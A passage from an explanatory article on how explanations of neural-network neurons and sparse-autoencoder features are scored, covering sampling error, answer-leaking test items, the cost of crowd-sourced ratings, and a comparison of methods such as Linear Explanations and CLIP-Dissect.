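The candidate with the highest estimated score then has a true score within twice this error of the best candidate's. With 95% confidence, the error is at most 0.012 for 50,000 images and 20,000 candidate words, and at most 0.082 for 1,000 images and the same words. Halving this limit takes four times as many images. The number of candidates matters much less. With 50,000 images, cutting the list to 1,000 words lowers the limit only from 0.012 to 0.010.

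The limits are much looser for rare concepts. Recall, precision and IoU are each computed over a subset of the inputs, so the size of that subset replaces n. If only 100 of the 50,000 images activate the unit or fit the explanation, the limit for IoU is 0.26, which guarantees very little. For AUC, nρ(1 − ρ) replaces n, where ρ is the concept's frequency, so 50,000 images count as about 50 when the concept appears in one image in 1,000.

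Accuracy converges fastest in Yan and colleagues' simulations but fails both label tests, so fast convergence is a poor reason to choose a metric. They have no formula for the error in correlation or AUPRC, the two strongest candidates. Instead, they measured the errors on synthetic data and on a ResNet-50's output neurons, and found that for most metrics the error shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

They also suggest using a bootstrap to check how much an explanation depends on the probing dataset. The bootstrap builds 100 new datasets, each the same size as the original, by drawing inputs from it at random with replacement. It then runs the explanation method on each one and counts how often the method chooses each explanation. For the neurons of a ResNet-50, the most frequent explanation appeared in 66.9% of runs on average with CLIP-Dissect and 79.2% with Network Dissection. On another image network,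 ConvNeXt, CLIP-Dissect was the more stable method, with 53.7% compared to 27.8% for Network Dissection. A single run on such a network often returns a label that would change with a slightly different sample of images.

The researcher can report a set of labels instead of one, adding the most frequent labels until they cover, say, 95 of the 100 runs. On the ResNet-50, covering 90% of runs took about three labels on average for CLIP-Dissect and two for Network Dissection. The increase in running time is modest, about 30% for 100 resamples with CLIP-Dissect, because the program computes the activations only once.

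Yan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right explanation, but the proof needs strong assumptions. The right explanation has to be among the candidates, and its true score has to beat every other candidate's by a fixed margin. Both assumptions can fail with a list of 20,000 words, because some neurons match no word well and many of the words are near-synonyms. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although every resample comes from the same original dataset. If that dataset is unrepresentative, the runs can all be wrong in the same way.

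A stable explanation can also be wrong because the metric is biased or because the dataset covers too few kinds of input. Oikarinen and colleagues cite a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model, in which Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the inputs that activated each neuron most. Some neurons seemed to respond to one thing on one dataset and to something completely different on another. Resampling a single dataset can't reveal this. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that part of the cause was looking only at top inputs, which amounts to measuring recall.

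### Test items that give the answer away

In NeuronEval, the concept vector should depend on the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found test sets where a simple rule can produce a high-scoring concept vector without using the explanation.

The clearest case comes from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of language model features together with their scores. In a test called fuzzing, a language model gets an explanation and short excerpts with some tokens marked, and has to classify whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. A typical run has 20 excerpts that activate the feature and five that don't, and the score is balanced accuracy.

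In activating excerpts, the program that builds the test marks only tokens with at least 30% of the excerpt's highest activation. In non-activating excerpts, it marks random tokens, and it sets their number by counting every active token in the activating excerpts, including weak ones. The non-activating excerpts therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9. In one run, every non-activating excerpt has two marks and every activating excerpt has one, so one can classify all 25 correctly by counting marks.

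Across 1,001 stored runs on 500 features of GPT-2 small, a rule that only counts marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the published code, which also reproduced the stored order of the excerpts. Chen tells the counting rule how many marks the non-activating excerpts have, which gives it an unfair advantage. Without this information, a version of the rule scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. The comparison was inconclusive on 27 runs for another model, Gemma.

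OpenAI's simulation test also leaks information through the order of its excerpts, because the published files list the five strongest excerpts of each top-and-random sample first. Chen tried a rule that predicts 1 for every token in the first five excerpts and 0 for the rest. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, its average correlation with the real activations was 0.227, against 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 wasn't given this order, so its predictions didn't use it. The rule's score shows how much correlation a predictor can get from knowing which excerpts are strong, without knowing which tokens in them matter.

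Chen also calculates the most that such knowledge can earn. A prediction that gives every token in an excerpt the same value can't have a correlation above

η = √(variance of activations between excerpts / total variance).

On these neurons η averages 0.288. An explanation can legitimately get this credit by naming the topic of the excerpts that strongly activate the neuron, but an overall correlation doesn't show how much of the score comes from individual tokens. Chen recommends reporting the correlation within excerpts separately.

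Language models don't necessarily use these cues. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing excerpts so that both kinds had the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, at 0.499, but the score of Llama-3.1-70B changed by only 0.001, so at least this scorer apparently didn't depend on the marks. On new excerpts cut at random positions, Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, had an average correlation of 0.331 when given the real explanations and 0.013 when given explanations shuffled between features. A good explanation can therefore get a score that position and mark-counting rules can't match.

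Chen doesn't show that any published ranking of features or methods is wrong. A test for such errors, with criteria fixed in advance, found none, but in all 200 trials it also missed a cue that Chen had planted, so the result is only weak evidence that the rankings are right. Chen recommends reporting, next to each score, the best result that any rule can get on the same items without using the explanation.

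### High scores without learned features

Scores can also be high when training contributed little to the features. Heap and colleagues compared trained and random language models, and the gap in fuzzing scores between the two narrowed as the models grew from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Features from the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, but the fuzzing scores did not reflect this difference.

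In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and restricted the autoencoder's training instead. When they kept its feature directions close to their random starting values, explanations of its features scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 after full training. Each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for learning. When they froze the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

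## Collecting human ratings for the whole range of activations

Correlation did best when Oikarinen and colleagues compared metrics, but it needs a concept value for every image in the probing dataset, and in a human study each value costs money. Oikarinen, Yan, Akshay Kulkarni and Weng ran their studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where they showed raters an explanation with 15 images and asked them to select the images that fit. Each task cost $0.06, including a $0.01 fee to the site, so one rating of one image cost $0.004. At that rate, testing a single explanation with three ratings for each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would cost $600, and comparing five methods on 200 neurons would cost $600,000.

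*Beyond Top Activations* introduces two ways to reduce this cost. One selects the most useful images to show, and the other extracts more information from each vote.

### Choosing the images

Random selection works badly because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, a random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing no examples of it. The concept vector is then all zeros, and the correlation is undefined.

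Correlation is the average, across images, of the activation times the concept value, with both measured in standard deviations from their means. Most of these products are close to zero, and a few are very large. The most precise way to estimate the average from a sample is importance sampling, which here means drawing each image with a probability proportional to the absolute value of its product.

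The products depend on the concept labels, which nobody has collected yet, so the team uses SigLIP's estimates in their place. For a dataset of n images, the probability of drawing image x is

q(x) = 0.8 × q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 × 1/n.

The second term, uniform sampling, gives every image at least a fifth of the chance it would have in a random draw, so raters can still see images for which SigLIP's estimate is badly wrong.

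Each sampled image then gets a weight of (1/n) / q(x). An image that was 100 times as likely to be sampled as in a random draw gets a weight of 1/100, and an image with the lowest possible chance gets a weight of 5. With these weights, the estimate approaches the correlation over the whole dataset as the sample grows. Top-and-random sampling counts every sampled image equally. If it takes 25 of the top 100 images and 25 random ones from 50,000, each top image represents four images and each random one represents 2,000. Giving them equal weight biases the estimate, and a larger sample of this kind would make it more precise without removing the bias.

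A small sample can still mislead if the unit is very rarely active. Suppose an ideal unit activates on 50 of 50,000 images, and its explanation fits those 50 and 50 others. The true correlation is 0.71. Even with perfect concept estimates, nearly all the guided draws are from the 50 activating images, where the products are largest. In about five out of six samples of 180, raters never see an image that the explanation gets wrong, so the estimated correlation is close to 1. Sparse autoencoder features can be this rare, so they may need larger samples than the image neurons the team tested.

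How much the guidance helps depends on how well SigLIP recognizes the concept. The team tested this without rater noise on all 2,048 neurons in layer 4 of a ResNet-50, drawing 180 images for each neuron. The table groups the neurons by SigLIP's AUC for each neuron's concept, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The error is the average difference between the estimated and true correlations, as a fraction of the true correlation.

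| SigLIP's AUC | Neurons | Error, uniform sampling | Error, importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

Poor guidance helps very little but does no harm. If no suitable model exists, an evaluator can draw images in proportion to the square of their standardized activation. This also worked much better than uniform sampling, though not as well as using SigLIP.

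### Combining the votes

Mechanical Turk raters disagreed with the ImageNet labels on about 23% of ratings. The usual remedy, taking the majority vote of three raters, works badly for rare concepts. With a 23% error rate, the majority of three is wrong 13.4% of the time. If 10 of 1,000 images show the concept, majority voting labels about 9 of them correctly and adds about 133 false positives. A unit that activated on exactly those 10 images would have a correlation of only about 0.21 with these labels, even though its explanation is perfect.

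Bayesian aggregation replaces the vote with the probability that the concept is present, given the ratings. Let π be the probability before anyone has voted (the prior), η the raters' error rate, and y the number of yes votes among m. Then

P(present) = π(1 − η)^y η^(m−y) / [π(1 − η)^y η^(m−y) + (1 − π) η^y (1 − η)^(m−y)].

With a prior of 5% and an error rate of 23%, an image has a 66% chance of showing the concept if all three raters say yes, 15% if two do, and 1.5% if one does. Two yes votes are weak evidence because 95% of images lack the concept, and two raters will wrongly say yes to some of them. In the example with 1,000 images, using these probabilities raises the perfect explanation's correlation from about 0.21 to about 0.35. Much of the noise remains, so scores from three raters understate how well rare concepts match a unit.

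The prior can be the same for every image (a uniform prior) or SigLIP's estimate for each image. Uniform priors from 2% to 20% worked about equally well. The SigLIP prior affects the result much more. If SigLIP estimates a 0.1% chance that an image shows the concept, three unanimous yes votes raise it only to 3.6%.

### What the savings amount to

To test importance sampling and Bayesian aggregation together, the team collected nine ratings for each of 600 images for 10 ResNet-50 neurons, and compared the estimated correlations with those from the ImageNet labels. They also simulated raters with a 23% error rate. Combining the two techniques gave the lowest error in both tests. In the simulation, uniform sampling with majority voting needed about 40 times as many ratings to reach the same error. Importance sampling reduces the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, and Bayesian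 aggregation reduces the ratings per image by a factor of about 3. Aggregation helps much less without importance sampling, because a random sample contains so few images with the concept. With uniform sampling, it still took 25 times as many ratings as the combination.

By this estimate, the team's main study cost $2,160, whereas equally accurate results from uniform sampling would have cost about $90,000. For the 180 images and three raters the team chose, the validation data suggest an average error of about 25% with the uniform prior and 20% with the SigLIP prior. A score for one neuron is therefore rough, but random errors partly cancel in an average over 100 neurons.

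In an earlier version of *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, from June 2025, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues estimated that sampling would cut costs by a factor of 30, aggregation by 5 and the two together by 150, reducing the cost of a study from $108,000 to $720. They measured a rater error of 13% using five neurons with 300 images each. After doubling the number of neurons and the number of images for each, they found a higher error rate and revised the combined saving to about a quarter of the original estimate. They also doubled the images per explanation in the main study, from 90 to 180, and went from two raters to three.

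Even the revised figures may be somewhat favorable, because the team picked ImageNet classes with little ambiguity for the validation, and real explanations are often vaguer. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement between raters (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.40 in the validation but only 0.27 and 0.19 for the two networks in the main study. But kappa tends to be lower when a concept is rare, so the drop doesn't prove that raters made more mistakes. Three of the paper's authors rated images for the 10 validation neurons and reached 0.77, so careful raters would remove much of the noise, though each rating would cost more.

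### Explaining a neuron with a weighted sum

The method that performed best in the main study came from an earlier paper by Oikarinen and Weng, two of the same researchers. They wanted to know how much of a neuron's effect on the network comes from its strongest activations. They set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every image in the ImageNet validation set. The 100 most activating images, the only ones CLIP-Dissect considers in its usual setting, accounted for 1.5% of the total change. The top 10% of images accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

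A top-100 image thus matters more than seven times as much as an average one, but 100 images are too few to make up much of the total. The measure adds up absolute changes in the loss, so thousands of tiny changes can outweigh a few large ones. Someone who cares only about the images where a neuron changes the network's answer might give the top images more weight.

Their method, Linear Explanations, tries to account for all activations by describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. For a neuron that responds to dogs and, more weakly, to other pets, the predicted activation on an image is

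w₁ × P(dog | image) + w₂ × P(pet | image).

The program first builds a table of how probable each concept is in each image. The probabilities come from dataset labels or from SigLIP, which Oikarinen and Weng calibrated on ImageNet's labels so that its outputs behave like probabilities. A sparse regression then finds concepts that help predict the activations. The program adds these one at a time, up to ten, and stops when no further concept raises the correlation on separate validation images by more than 0.02.

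One ResNet-50 neuron shows why the lower activations matter. The images that activate it most show snow and skiing, and the older methods described only those. At lower activations the neuron responds to dog-like animals, and the linear explanation includes these animals as well as snow and skiing.

Linear explanations of neurons in the ResNet-50's layer 4 had an average correlation of 0.377 when SigLIP predicted whether concepts were present in held-out images, compared with 0.187 for CLIP-Dissect. They used 4.7 concepts on average, while CLIP-Dissect used one. Limiting linear explanations to a single concept lowers their correlation to 0.241, so most of their lead comes from combining concepts.

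Oikarinen and Weng also replaced each neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's loss. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the neuron's mean activation scores 0. Linear explanations scored 0.073 and CLIP-Dissect 0.022, so by this stricter test even the better explanations capture little of what the neuron contributes.

### Five methods compared

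The main study in *Beyond Top Activations* covers 100 random neurons in layer 4 of a ResNet-50 and 100 in the last layer of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. To save money, the team first scored a longer list of methods with SigLIP alone and kept five. They limited Linear Explanations to one concept per neuron because raters would have had to label each additional concept separately.

Its competitors were CLIP-Dissect, MAIA, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect. INVERT picks the class or broader category whose images the neuron separates best from the rest, as measured by AUC. Describe-and-Dissect uses pretrained models to describe the most activating images. The table gives the average correlation under both priors.

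| Method | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, uniform prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations had the highest score in every column, from about 0.10 to 0.25. A correlation of 0.245 means the explanation accounts for about 6% of the variance in a neuron's activations. Rater noise is only part of the reason the scores are low, since the same single-concept explanations scored just 0.24 and 0.30 when SigLIP supplied all the labels. The team also points to neurons with several unrelated roles, such as one in the ResNet-50 that activates on both trains and invertebrates. A few ViT neurons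 were much easier to explain, with correlations above 0.5. One of them seems to respond only to ibex and mountain goats.

MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, the two methods based on language models, did no better than the simpler ones. The team thinks this is because both methods look mainly at the images that activate a neuron most, which makes their descriptions too specific, and because the quality of their descriptions varies more from neuron to neuron. MAIA sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which no rater could match to an image. The study ran MAIA with GPT-4o and Describe-and-Dissect with Llama 3.1-8B, both from 2024, so its results are weak evidence of what the methods could do with current models.

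### Is the win circular?

One reason to doubt the ranking is that Oikarinen and Weng invented the winning method. This is a weak objection on its own, because they also worked on CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect, and Describe-and-Dissect did poorly.

SigLIP's role is more troubling because it influenced both the explanations and their evaluation. It supplied the concept labels that Linear Explanations learned from, helped select the five finalists, guided the choice of images, and set the prior in two of the table's four columns. If SigLIP wrongly detects a concept in certain images, Linear Explanations may choose that concept to explain a neuron, and the SigLIP prior will then favor the same mistake when the votes are counted.

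Using SigLIP to sample images is less of a concern than using it for the prior, because the weights correct for which images SigLIP favors, at least in large samples. The prior directly affects the labels, and replacing it with a uniform one removes much of Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect. On the ViT, the lead falls from 0.088 to 0.008. With the uniform prior, the lead isn't statistically significant on either network (p = 0.06 on the ResNet-50 and 0.43 on the ViT), although Linear Explanations still beats the other three methods significantly on both.

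Replacing the uniform prior with SigLIP's multiplied the ViT score of Linear Explanations by 2.4, that of CLIP-Dissect by 1.7, and that of MAIA by 2.3. MAIA doesn't learn from SigLIP's labels, so the size of this change doesn't prove favoritism. Better labels help most where noise caused the most error, probably with rare concepts. The validation found lower errors with the SigLIP prior, but it used clear ImageNet classes, many of which SigLIP recognizes almost perfectly, so it can't show whether the prior is fair to the more varied concepts in the main study.

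The team first replies that the order of the methods is "quite consistent" however they combine the votes. This is true of first place, which Linear Explanations also took under majority voting on both networks. The lower ranks are less consistent. On the ViT, MAIA rises from last to third when the SigLIP prior replaces the uniform one.

They also tried other models. With SigLIP 2 for the prior, Linear Explanations stayed ahead, at 0.179 and 0.259, but SigLIP 2 belongs to the same family and may share its mistakes. A test in the 2024 paper is more convincing. When Oikarinen and Weng scored their explanations with a CLIP model, their score on the ResNet-50 fell from 0.377 to 0.296, while CLIP-Dissect's fell only from 0.187 to 0.173. So the shared family of models had helped their method, but it kept about two thirds of its lead with a scorer that, if anything, should have favored CLIP-Dissect.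 That test used the longer explanations, though, while the human study used single concepts.

The last check doesn't use SigLIP as a judge. For each class in three other image collections, the team picked the ResNet-50 neuron whose explanation was closest in meaning to the class name, then measured how well that neuron alone separated the class from other images. Neurons found through Linear Explanations had an average AUC of 0.787 on CIFAR-10, 0.746 on CIFAR-100 and 0.727 on Places365. The best competitor reached 0.763, 0.733 and 0.726. The test comes from the Describe-and-Dissect paper, so the team didn't design it to suit Linear Explanations. But the margins on CIFAR-100 and Places365 are small, and the test covers neither MAIA nor the ViT. Together with the human ratings, it supports placing Linear Explanations at or near the top, but the evidence for a clear lead over CLIP-Dissect on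 one-concept explanations still depends on trusting SigLIP.

### When SigLIP is enough

For many purposes, an evaluator doesn't need human raters. In the validation, scoring with SigLIP alone was about as accurate as using 800 human ratings per explanation with a uniform prior, or 100 with the SigLIP prior. The team recommends SigLIP alone for evaluators who can collect fewer than 100 ratings per explanation, a combination of both for 100 to 1,000, and human ratings with a uniform prior above that. Their own study used 540 ratings per explanation, which is in the middle range.

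These thresholds come from familiar objects in ordinary photographs. For medical images or other specialist material, an evaluator would first need to check SigLIP against some expert labels. Mechanical Turk raters might do no better than SigLIP, since they also lack expert knowledge. SigLIP alone is also a poor way to compare a method trained on its labels with one that isn't. Human ratings with a uniform prior are worth the extra money for that comparison. At 1,000 ratings per explanation, repeating the main study would cost about $4,000.
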